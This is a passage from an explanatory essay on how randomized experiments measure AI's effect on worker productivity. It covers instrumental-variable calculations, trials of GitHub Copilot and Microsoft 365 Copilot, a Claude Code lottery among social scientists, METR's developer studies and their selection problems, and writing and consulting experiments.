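If workers with the offer finish 103 tasks a month on average and the others finish 100, the offer effect is 3%. The difference in use is 50 − 20 = 30 points, so the effect of use among compliers is 3% / 0.30 = 10%. Put another way, every 100 workers with the offer finish 300 extra tasks between them, and 30 people account for all of these, which is ten tasks each. (The 10% is relative to the average worker. If compliers would have finished only 80 tasks without AI, ten more is a gain of 12.5% for them.)

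In 1994, the economists Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist worked out the conditions under which this calculation is valid. Even when those conditions hold, the 10% applies only to the compliers. A firm that made AI compulsory would mainly change the work of the 50 people who had turned down the offer, and the experiment doesn't measure how AI would affect them.

### How the assumptions fail

Dividing by a small difference in use magnifies any error in the offer effect. If the difference is 30 percentage points, an error of one percentage point in the offer effect becomes an error of 3.3 points in the effect of use.

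The calculation attributes the offer's entire effect to AI use. Suppose the firm also invited the winners to a workshop on planning their week, which raised the output of all the winners by 1%. AI would then account for only 2 of the 3 points, and the true effect among compliers would be 6.7%. Extra attention from a manager could bias the estimate in the same way. Training in the AI tool itself is less of a problem because it raises output mostly through use of the tool, but the estimate then measures the effect of AI with training, and a firm that buys the licences without the training should expect a smaller gain.

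Colleagues also share what they produce and what they learn. At Microsoft, Savelieva found that first use of coding agents spread mainly through engineers' social networks, so if a firm gives a tool to half an office, the other half may start using it too. Someone who never opens the tool may still benefit from a colleague's AI-written report. If such spillovers raise the control group's output by 1%, the measured offer effect falls from 3% to about 2%, and the estimated effect of use falls from 10% to about 7%. If people without AI instead lose time checking the extra code their colleagues now write, and finish 1% less of their own work, the estimated effect of use rises to about 13%. Firms can limit both problems by assigning AI at random to whole teams or offices, although this leaves fewer independent units to compare.

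Contamination is easier to deal with if the researcher can see it. In the example, 20% of the control group used AI, and the division already accounts for them. But if half of those people had used private chatbot accounts unknown to the firm, and every AI user in the group offered AI had used the firm's own tool, the recorded difference in use would be 40 points and the estimate would be 7.5%. Software logs are especially prone to this error because they usually record only one product. Recorded or not, people who buy their own AI are not compliers, so the estimate leaves them out, even though they may well be the people who gain most.

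The calculation also assumes that the offer doesn't discourage anyone from using AI. A worker who would have tried AI on her own but refuses it once her employer promotes it would violate this assumption, though such workers are probably rare.

### Copilot at three companies

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an anonymous Fortune 100 company that randomly offered engineers an early, autocomplete version of GitHub's Copilot. The Congressional Research Service's *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* dates the rollout to 2022 at Microsoft and 2023 at the other two. According to MIT Sloan, the companies designed and ran the experiments, giving some engineers the tool before the rest, and the researchers analysed the data.

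Across 4,867 developers, using Copilot raised the number of completed tasks by 26.08%, with a standard error of 10.3%, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%. The low end would be a modest gain, but at the high end two developers with Copilot would complete almost as many tasks as three without it.

Less experienced developers adopted Copilot more often and also gained more from it. The 26% therefore gives their gains more weight than an average over all developers would. Suppose half of a workforce is junior and half senior. The offer leads 60% of the juniors and 20% of the seniors to use the tool, and using it raises output by 30% for juniors and 10% for seniors. Three-quarters of the compliers are then junior, so the average effect among compliers is 25%, while the average for the whole workforce would be 20%.

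Cui and colleagues removed few people after the draw. Microsoft's data began with 1,746 individuals, and the researchers kept the 1,538 who were software developers. They then dropped 16 who had changed organisation within the company and one who had adopted Copilot early. Dropping people who moved could bias the result if having AI influenced who moved, but 16 people are about 1% of the sample and could hardly produce a 26% gain.

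### Why thousands of developers were not enough

Incomplete take-up widens the confidence interval as well as shrinking the offer effect. If a firm offers AI to half of N people, the standard error of the effect of use is roughly

2s / (c√N),

where s is the standard deviation of output divided by its average, and c is the difference in use between the groups. Developers' task counts are very uneven, since one person may close ten small tasks while another spends the month on a single hard one. Suppose s is 1, so that output varies by as much as its average. With 4,867 people and perfect compliance, the standard error would be 2.9%. With a 30-point difference in use, it would be 9.6%, and the firm would need 11 times as many people, or about 54,000, to get back to 2.9%.

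A company also loses precision if it randomizes teams instead of individuals, because teammates share projects and deadlines. If it has promised the tool to everyone, it can't wait for more data, because the comparison ends when the control group gets access.

The published version of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* describes each experiment as noisy and notes that results varied between them, so the pooled 26% may not be right for any of the three companies.

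Statistically significant results from noisy experiments also tend to be too large. With a standard error of 10.3%, only estimates above about 20% are significant. If the true effect were 10%, an experiment this noisy would produce a significant gain about one time in six, and those significant estimates would average about 26%. Copilot's true effect may not have been 10%, but this is a reason to think 26% is less likely than the headline implies, and the evidence that Copilot helped at all is stronger than the evidence on how much it helped.

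### An office assistant at 66 firms

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) estimated the effect of offering people AI much more precisely, but it measured how they spent their time, not what they achieved. It tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's email, meeting and document software, which is separate from GitHub Copilot. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms recruited 7,137 workers for the study and gave a random half of them licences for up to six months.

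About 90% of the workers with licences tried the assistant, but the average one used it in only 41% of weeks. Average use ranged from 6% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another, and a worker's firm predicted use much better than her earlier work habits did. Dillon and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of being offered the assistant separately from the effect of using it regularly, which they defined as using it in at least half the weeks.

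| Outcome | Average before | Effect of the offer | Effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours a week on email | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Email conversations answered per week | 13.6 | −0.1 (not significant) | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Hours a week in video meetings | 5.2 | +0.1 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Hours from starting to completing a document | 187 | −5 (not significant) | −10 (not significant) |
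| The same, for documents with several authors | 288 | −42 | −73 |
| Documents completed per week | 0.76 | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |

The document times count all elapsed time, including nights and weekends, so a saving of 73 hours means a shared document was ready about three days sooner, not that anyone worked 73 fewer hours.

The fall in email time is the clearest result. Workers answered about as many conversations as before, so they seem to have done the same correspondence faster. But the software counted email time from when people opened messages in a reading pane, so someone who read an AI summary in a separate chat window may have appeared to save more time than she did. The researchers also report that regular users gained about four hours a week of "concentration time", which they defined as blocks of at least 30 minutes without email during the working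 day. Spending less time on email tends to increase this measure, whatever people do with those hours.

The offer raised the share of regular users by about 36 percentage points (1.3 hours divided by 3.6). The 3.6-hour estimate depends on the assumption that the offer saved time only by turning people into regular users. But someone who used the assistant in a third of the weeks probably saved some time too, and the calculation attributes that saving to regular users. If half the workers with licences were occasional users who each saved half an hour a week, regular use would save about 2.9 hours, not 3.6. The offer effect of 1.3 hours, or 11% of email time, does not depend on this assumption.

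People used the assistant most in meetings, but meetings got no shorter. The estimated effect of being offered the assistant rules out a fall in meeting time of more than about a minute a week. Dillon and colleagues suggest that a worker can change how she handles her inbox on her own, but needs her colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting. Firms could buy at most 300 licences at the time, and the median worker had only one close colleague with the assistant. An experiment that gives AI to scattered individuals can't measure what would happen if a whole department had it and reorganised its meetings.

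The researchers looked for such team effects by splitting workers into two halves according to how many of their close colleagues had licences. The offer cut time spent on email by 1.4 hours in the half with more licensed colleagues and by 1.2 hours in the other half, and none of the differences between the halves was significant. This is weak evidence against team effects, because even in the half with more licensed colleagues, an average of only 37% of colleagues had the assistant.

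Some control workers obtained licences despite the draw, but the logs recorded this and the division accounted for it. The logs did not record the use of ChatGPT, which both groups could access. The experiment therefore measures the gain from adding Microsoft's assistant to whatever AI people already used. The researchers left out two other firms that agreed to take part but did not follow through with the random assignment.

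### A lottery among social scientists

A trial with social scientists lets us check how wrong a comparison of volunteers would have been, which neither of the previous experiments does. The researchers followed both people who had already chosen to use AI and people who got it by lottery.

Lyttelton and Wilmers recruited participants through MIT, offered half of them two free months of Claude Code, and gave the others gift cards. Participants had to work with quantitative data and have an empirical paper from the previous six months. Anthropic donated the subscriptions and funded the study jointly with the Gates Foundation.

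Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports the opening survey of 1,260 researchers from February and March 2026. One in five used a coding agent more than once a week. The share was 39% among economists and 6% among public health researchers. Researchers with typically male names were twice as likely to use one as those with typically female names, and researchers at top universities were 40% more likely to than others.

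Over the previous six months, these adopters had posted about 75% more working papers than other researchers in the same discipline and at the same career stage. They had also started about 10% more empirical projects and sent out more grant proposals, but they had not submitted more papers to journals. The comparison did not adjust for university, and researchers at top universities may have more money and assistants.

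The dates also suggest that selection explains part of the lead in working papers. Discussion of coding agents surged only in late December 2025, so many adopters had probably used one for just part of the six months. If someone started using an agent in January, it probably contributed little to a paper she had posted in October.

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports an experiment that began in March 2026 with researchers who had not yet adopted coding agents. The organisers randomly gave 400 of them access and surveyed both this group and a control group over six months. They also followed about 250 people who had already adopted agents voluntarily. Those given access started 14% more empirical projects than the control group, but they did not submit or post more papers. The voluntary adopters produced more research than non-adopters, and an AI grader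 scored their work higher. The grader may favour prose edited by AI, so the quality scores are weaker evidence than the counts of projects and papers.

### Does selection explain the adopters' lead?

Some of the adopters' advantage probably comes from more productive researchers choosing to use coding agents, but the trial is a weak test of how much, because the offer changed what people did so little. For the same reason, the trial is weak evidence that the agents do not help people finish papers.

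| Use of AI for | With free access | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | 34% | 25% | 9 points |
| Analysis | 42% | 35% | 7 points |
| Robustness checks | 39% | 28% | 11 points |

Even if AI caused the whole 75% lead in working papers, an offer that led only 7 in every 100 people to use AI in a way that mattered would raise the average number of papers by only about 5%. The opening survey implies that researchers without coding agents posted about two-thirds of a working paper each in six months, and counts that low vary widely between people. With 400 people in each group, the margin of error would be roughly 17 percentage points either way. The trial would almost certainly not detect a 5% rise, so finding no increase in papers is compatible even with the extreme claim that selection explains none of the lead.

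However, the 7 points may understate how much the offer changed researchers' use of AI. Dividing the 14% rise in projects by 0.07 gives an effect of 200%, and it is hard to believe that AI tripled the number of projects researchers started. The survey questions were about AI in general, and 81% of the researchers in the opening survey had already tried chatbots for research. Someone who switched from a chatbot to a coding agent would give the same answers as before, even though her work might have changed a lot. Part of the 14% may also be due to chance. A better divisor would be the difference between the groups in regular use of coding agents. If that difference were 30 points and regular use increased working papers by 75%, the offer would have raised them by about 22%, which the trial would probably have detected.

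The control group was also catching up in its use of coding agents. Among the researchers surveyed, regular use rose from 20% in March to 40% in October. Only 31% of those given access paid for a subscription after the two free months ended, so many of them may have had no more access than the control group for much of the trial.

Six months is also short for social science. A project that someone started in May with an agent's help would rarely be ready for a journal by September. Faster work on papers already under way could have shown up in time, so the result counts against a large, immediate effect on finishing papers. It provides little evidence about whether researchers will turn the additional projects into papers in 2027 or abandon them.

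The lottery estimates what a free account does for researchers who had no account by March 2026. Even a perfect trial of this kind would not measure what AI did for those who had already adopted agents, because it excluded them from the draw. They may have started early because they had the most to gain, and they had longer to learn.

The two comparisons give similar results for the number of projects started. Adopters had started about 10% more in the opening survey, and the lottery produced a 14% increase. Selection is a more natural explanation for the adopters' lead in working papers, where the gap was 75% and random access made no detectable difference. The adopters' publication lists from before coding agents existed would show whether they already had that lead, as pay records did for the Danish chatbot users.

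Anthropic sells the tool that this trial tested. Microsoft likewise sells the two Copilots and employs some of the researchers who evaluated them. Even when the draw is fair, a sponsor can influence which outcomes researchers measure and when they stop. The favourable result in this trial concerns projects started, which is the easiest outcome to inflate. Participants decide for themselves what counts as a project, and those who had received a free subscription knew whose product they were reporting on. Anthropic did publish the less favourable result on papers, and put it in the summary.

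## When developers refuse to work without AI

METR tried a stricter design than a lottery for AI licences. It randomly chose which of each software developer's tasks could be done with AI and which had to be done without it. The design worked in early 2025, but by the end of that year so many developers objected to working without AI that METR no longer trusted its results.

### A coin flip for every task

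Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 open-source developers for the first trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and a typical project had over a million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. After these forecasts, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. They mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

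Randomizing tasks instead of people removes skill as a confounder, even in a tiny group. Suppose one developer needs an hour for a typical task without AI and another needs three. If only one of them gets AI, comparing their times mostly measures skill. If each developer has 20 tasks and a coin flip decides whether AI is allowed on each one, about half of each developer's tasks will allow AI, so the AI and non-AI groups will both contain work from both developers.

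Luck can still send harder tasks to one side. METR used the developers' forecasts to adjust for this, with a regression of roughly this form:

ln T = a + b ln F + τD + ε.

T is the time a task took, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and D is 1 if the coin flip assigned the task to allow AI. The percentage change in time due to AI is then e^τ − 1. METR estimated it at +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%, so developers were slower with AI. In the raw averages, tasks with AI took 34% longer, but the forecasts show that those tasks happened to be slightly harder. With only 246 tasks, chance differences in difficulty can change the estimate this much.

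Listing the tasks in advance also avoids the problem of measuring output by the amount of code. A developer with AI may write longer code or split one change into three, but neither adds to the number of listed tasks. Developers could still do more than a task required, and they wrote 47% more lines per forecast hour when they could use AI. The extra code might explain some of the extra time. However, developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed down less than the others.

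Developers could choose not to use AI on tasks randomly assigned to allow it, so the 19% slowdown is the effect of being allowed to use AI. This is probably close to the effect of using it, since developers used AI in about 84% of the AI-allowed tasks whose screen recordings METR examined. METR found only three breaches of the AI ban in 54 recordings.

### Objections to the first trial

Critics pointed out that 16 people is a small sample. METR replied that other ways of analysing the data gave a similar slowdown, but another 16 developers on other projects might have had different results. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates what repeat trials would find if the true effect varied between them as much as it does in medicine and economics. The results could range from 55% less time with AI to 193% more, and the chance of a slowdown was 66 to 79%. On that assumption, METR's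 trial is modest evidence that AI slowed experienced developers down, and weak evidence of how much.

Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, objected that one person's tasks are not independent. The simplest analysis of a trial assumes that the result on one task doesn't depend on which other tasks were randomly assigned to AI. But a developer who works out how part of a program operates in the morning can use that knowledge in the afternoon. This has little effect on the comparison if she learns as much with AI as without it, because later tasks of both kinds benefit. If she learns less with AI, later tasks of both kinds take longer, and the comparison misses that slowdown.

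Others objected that the developers knew their code too well for AI to add much. METR agrees, and lists familiarity and project size among five likely causes of the slowdown. It found that AI slowed developers more on the tasks they knew best, and says AI might save a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

The developers may also have lacked practice. Nearly all had used chatbots, but only 44% had used Cursor. METR answered that developers with Cursor experience were slowed down about as much as those without it, and that nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. But METR acknowledges that the trial was too small to compare subgroups reliably, so it could easily have missed a real benefit from practice.

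The 19% slowdown is now a historical result, measured with the tools of February to June 2025 among experts working on code they knew well. METR warned at the time that more reliable models might soon speed up the same developers.

### What developers thought had happened

METR also asked the developers to estimate the effect before and after the trial, and asked outside experts to forecast it after reading a detailed description of the design.

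| Source of the estimate | Change in time when developers can use AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts | −39% |
| 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| The developers, before the tasks | −24% |
| The developers, after the trial | −20% |
| Measured time | +19% |

The developers could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without it. But they were wrong about the difference AI made, and doing the work barely changed their minds. A developer never sees how long the same task would have taken under the other condition, so experience gives her little evidence to correct the error.

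The screen recordings suggest why AI might feel fast. Developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the AI's work. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Some also said working with AI took less effort, so they may have traded speed for ease, though METR considers the evidence on this unclear.

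This optimism may have caused some of the slowdown. People who are free to ignore a tool should not lose time by having it unless they misjudge when it helps or value something other than speed.

People now report much larger gains. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent said AI let them do tasks three times as fast. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's trial was finding a slowdown among a different group of people.

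Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR is weakly inclined to think they were more accurate because they knew about the earlier trial, but they may have overcorrected. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may also be overrepresented.

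The 39-point gap between belief and measurement in the first trial comes from 16 people using older tools, so subtracting it to correct these answers would be a mistake. METR knows of no other study that has compared survey answers with experimental results for the same people and the same measure.

### The second experiment

In August 2025, METR began a new experiment with the latest tools. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. METR estimated that AI changed the time per task by −18% for the returning developers (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new ones (confidence interval −15% to +9%).

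Neither result rules out a slowdown. Becker and colleagues published the figures in a February 2026 post that mainly explained why nobody should rely on them. Other posts nevertheless circulated claiming that METR had found an 18% productivity boost, a misreading that *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026) aims to correct.

The change since the first trial is clearer than the second result alone. Tasks took 1.19 times as long with AI as without it in the first trial and 0.82 times as long in the second, a fall of 31%. If the two estimates are independent, a rough 95% interval for that fall runs from 5% to 50%. But six of the original 16 developers did not return, and if AI had slowed those six the most, their absence would make the improvement look too large. METR has published both data sets, so an analyst could compare the ten returning developers with their own earlier results.

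The small estimate for new recruits is somewhat surprising because they worked on a wider range of projects, including some smaller and newer ones, where METR had expected AI to help more. Chance could explain this, and so could the way developers chose whether to take part and which tasks to submit.

### Why METR distrusted the figures

METR thinks AI probably sped these developers up by early 2026, but considers the data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup. The table shows how the main problems probably affect the estimate.

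| Problem | Probable effect on the estimated time saving |
|---|---|
| Developers who expect a lot from AI decline to join | Too small for developers in general |
| Developers withhold tasks they don't want to do without AI | Too small for their work as a whole |
| Pay is $50 an hour instead of $150 | Probably too small, because more people refuse |
| Developers abandon some tasks when the coin forbids AI | Too small, if those tasks would have taken longest |
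| Developers run several AI agents at once | Could be too small or too large |
| The finished work differs in quality | Too small if work with AI is better, too large if it is worse |

The pay cut makes the refusals hard to interpret. More developers turned down the second experiment than the first, but the second paid only a third as much. METR concluded from its interviews and surveys that higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the increase. It cannot cleanly separate their effect from that of lower pay because both changed between the experiments. Lower pay might also have drawn in less experienced developers, who could gain more from AI, though the participants still had a median of ten years' experience.

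Recording time was difficult because a developer may start an agent on one task and work on another while she waits, so even an honest record depends on what she counts as work. Suppose a task would take 40 minutes by hand. With an agent, she spends 10 minutes giving instructions and checking the result, and the agent runs for 50 minutes in between. If she records the full hour, AI appears to have added 50% to the time, although she worked 75% less. If she records 10 minutes but lost another 15 getting back into the task, the recorded saving is too large.

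In interpreting the refusals, METR assumes that people who dislike working without AI are the ones AI speeds up most. One participant said that working without it was like walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. This is good evidence that developers prefer AI, but the first trial showed that they can like a tool and think it helps while it slows them down. The median respondent in METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR treats that answer cautiously, partly because it had to estimate the salaries, and suggests a survey in which some respondents actually lose access for a month.

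### How much missing tasks can hide

Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had withheld some tasks from the experiment. One reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. If that estimate is right, AI would save 90% of the time on such a task, but the experiment's data would not include that saving.

Suppose developers submit 60% of their tasks, on which AI saves 5% of the time, and withhold the other 40%, on which it would save 50%. If all the tasks take equally long without AI, the true average saving is

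0.60 × 5% + 0.40 × 50% = 23%.

The coin flip gives the correct saving for the submitted tasks, 5%, but that is less than a quarter of the saving across submitted and withheld tasks combined. If the withheld tasks would take twice as long by hand as the submitted ones, AI would save about 31% of the total time.

The bias could also be much smaller, because METR's figure of 30% to 50% is a share of developers, not tasks. If 40% of developers each withheld a quarter of their tasks, only 10% of tasks would be missing. With the same savings as before, the true average would be 9.5%. METR believes only a minority of developers and tasks are missing, which limits the bias, but it can't say exactly how many.

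A researcher who doesn't want to guess the saving on the missing tasks can calculate worst-case bounds, an approach that the economist Charles Manski developed around 1990. Let p be the share of tasks that developers submit and m the average saving on those tasks. If the saving on withheld tasks lies somewhere between L and U, the average saving on all tasks must lie between

pm + (1 − p)L and pm + (1 − p)U.

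AI can't save more than 100% of the time on a task, but it can waste any amount, so the researcher has to assume a limit on the waste. If AI at worst doubles the time, a saving of −100%, the average saving in the example with 40% of tasks missing lies between 3 − 40 = −37% and 3 + 40 = 43%. A thousand more tasks from the same developers would not narrow this range, because they would carry no information about the tasks the developers withhold.

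The width of the range is (1 − p)(U − L), so it grows in proportion to the share of missing tasks. With 10% missing, the bounds are −5.5% and 14.5%. If 40% of tasks are missing and 30% of developers also refuse to take part, the experiment covers only 42% of the work the researcher wants to study, assuming all developers have the same amount of work. The bounds then widen to about −56% and 60%.

The range narrows if we assume that AI saves at least as much time on withheld tasks as on submitted ones. The true average in the first version of the example then lies between 5% and 43%. METR relies on a similar assumption when it says its estimate is probably a lower bound on the true speed-up. The assumption is reasonable if developers can tell which tasks AI helps with most. They might be able to do this even though they misjudged its average effect in the first trial.

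### Which tasks and developers gained most?

An independent analyst, TFD (2026), tested this on the second experiment's data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. TFD estimated a time saving of 6% across all developers. The estimated saving was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast, before the coin flip, that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest.

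The difference supports METR's argument only weakly. TFD tried several ways of dividing the tasks and deliberately chose a threshold that produced a large difference. The analysis gives no confidence intervals, so chance may explain the result. Also, only a fairly long task can have a forecast saving of an hour, so the difference may partly reflect task length.

The savings also seemed to differ between developers. TFD used a model that estimates a separate effect for each developer but pulls uncertain estimates towards the average. The largest estimated saving for any developer was 25%.

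TFD then made a rough allowance for missing data by assuming that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing. It assumed that the missing tasks gained more than the observed ones by the same margin as the 12% group over the 5% group, and that the missing developers resembled the one who gained most. Averaging these cases gave a saving of about 20%. TFD chose values that favoured a large effect and did not present the result as a best guess. The true saving could still be higher, because the missing tasks may lie outside the range of the data. For example, a developer might withhold 20-hour tasks that AI could finish in two hours.

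### Evidence that needs nobody to give up AI

In February 2026, METR listed several ways to redesign the experiment. It could pay more and run shorter trials, so that fewer developers refuse. It could assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would stop them from withholding particular tasks. But half of them would then have to give up AI entirely, so more might refuse to join, and skill would again differ between the groups by chance. METR also considered returning to fixed tasks, which everyone does either with or without AI.

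Other METR researchers have used records of ordinary work. METR's *Notas de investigación*, a Spanish-language list of its research notes, describes a study in which Amy Deng examined 5,305 transcripts of METR staff using Claude Code to see whether they could put an upper limit on the productivity gain. The transcripts contain tasks that people chose to give an agent, which are probably the tasks it does best, so the bias should run in the opposite direction from that in the developer experiment. The transcripts still don't record how long the same work would have taken by hand.

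In July, Thomas Kwa argued that under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold rise in code merged at Anthropic implies that coding agents alone more than doubled what individual researchers could do.

According to Lorica, METR's later assessment of Anthropic combined performance data, staffing records, staff surveys and interviews with roughly 15 employees. It drew on far more kinds of evidence than a trial of separate coding tasks, but it did not randomly assign who used AI.

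### One task and two models

METR's November 2026 pilot, which compared Fable 5 with the older Opus 4.6, restored random assignment without taking AI away from anyone. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud gave all participants the same script to speed up and randomly assigned each person one of the two models. METR measured how soon people with Fable 5 matched what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours, which gave a speed-up of 1.8 times.

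METR had lacked this kind of measurement. Its earlier work on optimisation tasks tested AI agents working alone. METR could only sketch a hypothetical curve for people working with AI, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*.

The new design fixes several faults of the developer experiments. Nobody has to work without AI, so people who depend on it have less reason to refuse. Participants can't withhold tasks because METR sets the task, and neither group can get easier ones by luck. Because the design counts only active human time, a participant doesn't have to decide whether to include the time an agent runs in the background, though she still has to separate the time she spends supervising it from the time she spends on other things.

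But the pilot has to compare different people, because someone who has already sped up the script can't start afresh with the other model. In a small group, the people using one model may by chance be more skilled than those using the other. The first developer trial avoided this problem by giving every developer tasks in both conditions.

A speed-up measured this way also depends on how quickly progress slows down. Suppose people with the older model cut a script's running time to 42 minutes after five hours and to 40 minutes after eight. If people with the newer model are always 2 minutes ahead, they reach 40 minutes after five hours. The speed-up is 8 / 5 = 1.6 times, although the final scripts may differ by only 2 minutes. The ratio is correct for someone who needs a running time of exactly 40 minutes, but it makes the models sound more different than their final results are.

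The largest loss is realism. Becker and colleagues (2025) criticised trials that gave programmers small artificial tasks, because real work requires more knowledge of the surrounding code and has no automatic score. Optimising a script is harder than those exercises, but it is still one task with a clear measure of success. METR warned in a July 2026 note that agents may do well on many textbook problems without being able to improve the highly optimised algorithms at leading AI companies. A 1.8-fold gain on one script is therefore weak evidence of how much a researcher would gain over a month of work, which includes deciding what to work on.

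Comparing two models also doesn't show how much either one helps compared with no AI, which many readers want to know. If people with Opus 4.6 would finish the script twice as fast as people without AI, Fable 5 would make them 3.6 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 gave no benefit, the figure would be 1.8. The pilot's results fit both cases equally well. Researchers could link a series of such comparisons back to a time when people still agreed to work without AI, but an error in any comparison would carry over into the total. The tasks would also have to stay the same while people's actual work changed.

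*We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes that experts estimate how long each of about 50 tasks would have taken someone without AI in 2022, and that engineers then do the tasks with the latest model. If each task took about an hour with AI, testing a new model would cost around $10,000, or perhaps ten times as much with specialists. Nobody would have to work without AI, but the times without AI would be guesses. If experts guessed 80 hours for a task that really took 40, the estimated speed-up over working without AI would be twice the true one. The comparison between two successive models would still be right, because both would use the same 80 hours.

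## How the choice of task and the worker's skill change the result

How much AI helps depends on who uses it and for what, so a different script or a more experienced group might have changed the speed-up METR measured in its pilot.

### Two roles of skill

Skill is not only a confounder. It is also a modifier when AI helps skilled people more, or less, than it helps others.

Suppose half of a firm's developers are experts who finish 12 tasks a week without AI, and half are novices who finish 6. AI adds 1 task a week for an expert and 3 for a novice. If only the experts adopt it, users finish 13 tasks and non-users finish 6, but skill accounts for 6 of the 7 tasks in that difference. If the firm instead gives AI to a random half of its staff, the group with AI averages 11 tasks and the control group averages 9, and the difference of 2 is the true average effect.

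Randomisation has removed skill as a confounder, but the effect of AI still depends on skill. AI adds 1 task for experts and 3 for novices, so the average gain of 2, from a trial with equal numbers of each, matches neither group. At a firm where nine in ten developers were experts, an equally sound trial of the same tool would show an average gain of only 1.2 tasks.

### The average depends on the weights

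Tasks modify the effect of AI too. Let τ(s,k) be the average effect for workers of skill s on tasks of kind k, and let w(s,k) be the share of a trial's observations that come from that combination. Then

average effect = Σ w(s,k) × τ(s,k),

where the sum runs over every combination and the weights add up to 1. The table gives invented values for the time AI saves, assuming that every task takes an hour without it.

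| | Routine tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 40% | 10% |
| Experts | 20% | −20% |

Suppose AI saves novices 40% of their time on routine tasks and 10% on hard ones, while it saves experts 20% on routine tasks but adds 20% to their time on hard ones. One team recruits 80% novices and sets 90% routine tasks, so it finds an average saving of about 33% (0.72 × 40 + 0.08 × 10 + 0.18 × 20 − 0.02 × 20). Another team recruits 80% experts and sets 80% hard tasks, and finds that people take about 6% longer with AI. Both teams randomised properly and tested the same tool, so the difference comes from their choice of workers and tasks, and larger samples would not remove it.

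If the second team had kept its experts but used the first team's tasks, it would have found a saving of about 20%, so the task mix accounts for about two-thirds of the disagreement in this example. A reader who knows the four separate effects can weight them by the mix of tasks and workers in her own workplace, but a trial that included no hard tasks gives her no estimate of the effect on those tasks.

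An average across studies depends on the tasks researchers happened to study, which may not resemble anyone's job. Coupé and Wu (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, combined early research and estimated that generative AI raises productivity by 17% on average, with large differences between studies. They also found some evidence of larger gains in experiments than in quasi-experimental studies, such as staggered rollouts. If able early adopters were the main source of error, the quasi-experimental studies would be expected to show the larger gains. The gains may be larger in experiments because experimenters chose tasks that suit AI.

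### Writing with an early ChatGPT

One of the first large experiments used tasks that suited ChatGPT very well. Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations, with an incentive to do them well. A random half got ChatGPT, which cut their average time by 40%, equivalent to finishing 67% more tasks per hour.

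According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang on the productivity effects of LLMs* (2023), ChatGPT raised the quality of work by 18% and narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker workers. The rise in quality means that people did not gain speed by turning in worse work. Two weeks later, those given ChatGPT were twice as likely to say they used it in their real job.

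These are strong results for short pieces of professional writing in 2023. A writing task for an online experiment has to make sense to someone who has never met the client, so the trial does not measure how AI affects the part of the job that depends on knowing the client.

### Consultants on both sides of a frontier

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how the choice of task changes AI's effect, with 758 people at Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. Participants first did a task similar to the main one without AI, as a baseline. They were then randomly assigned to work without AI, with OpenAI's model GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

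Senior consultants designed the tasks with the researchers. Eighteen of the tasks, such as inventing a product and planning its launch, were within GPT-4's abilities. On these, people with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better work. The designers also deliberately looked for a task beyond GPT-4's abilities. They chose a brand strategy case in which the figures in a spreadsheet and clues in interview notes suggested different answers.

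Harvard Business School AI Institute's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) gives the results for that case. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants reached the right answer, compared with 70.6% with GPT-4 and 60% with GPT-4 plus the introduction. GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed the clue in the interviews, and many consultants followed its answer. The published abstract describes the loss as "19% less likely", but 19 is the difference in percentage points. The relative fall is about 23% if the two AI groups were the same size.

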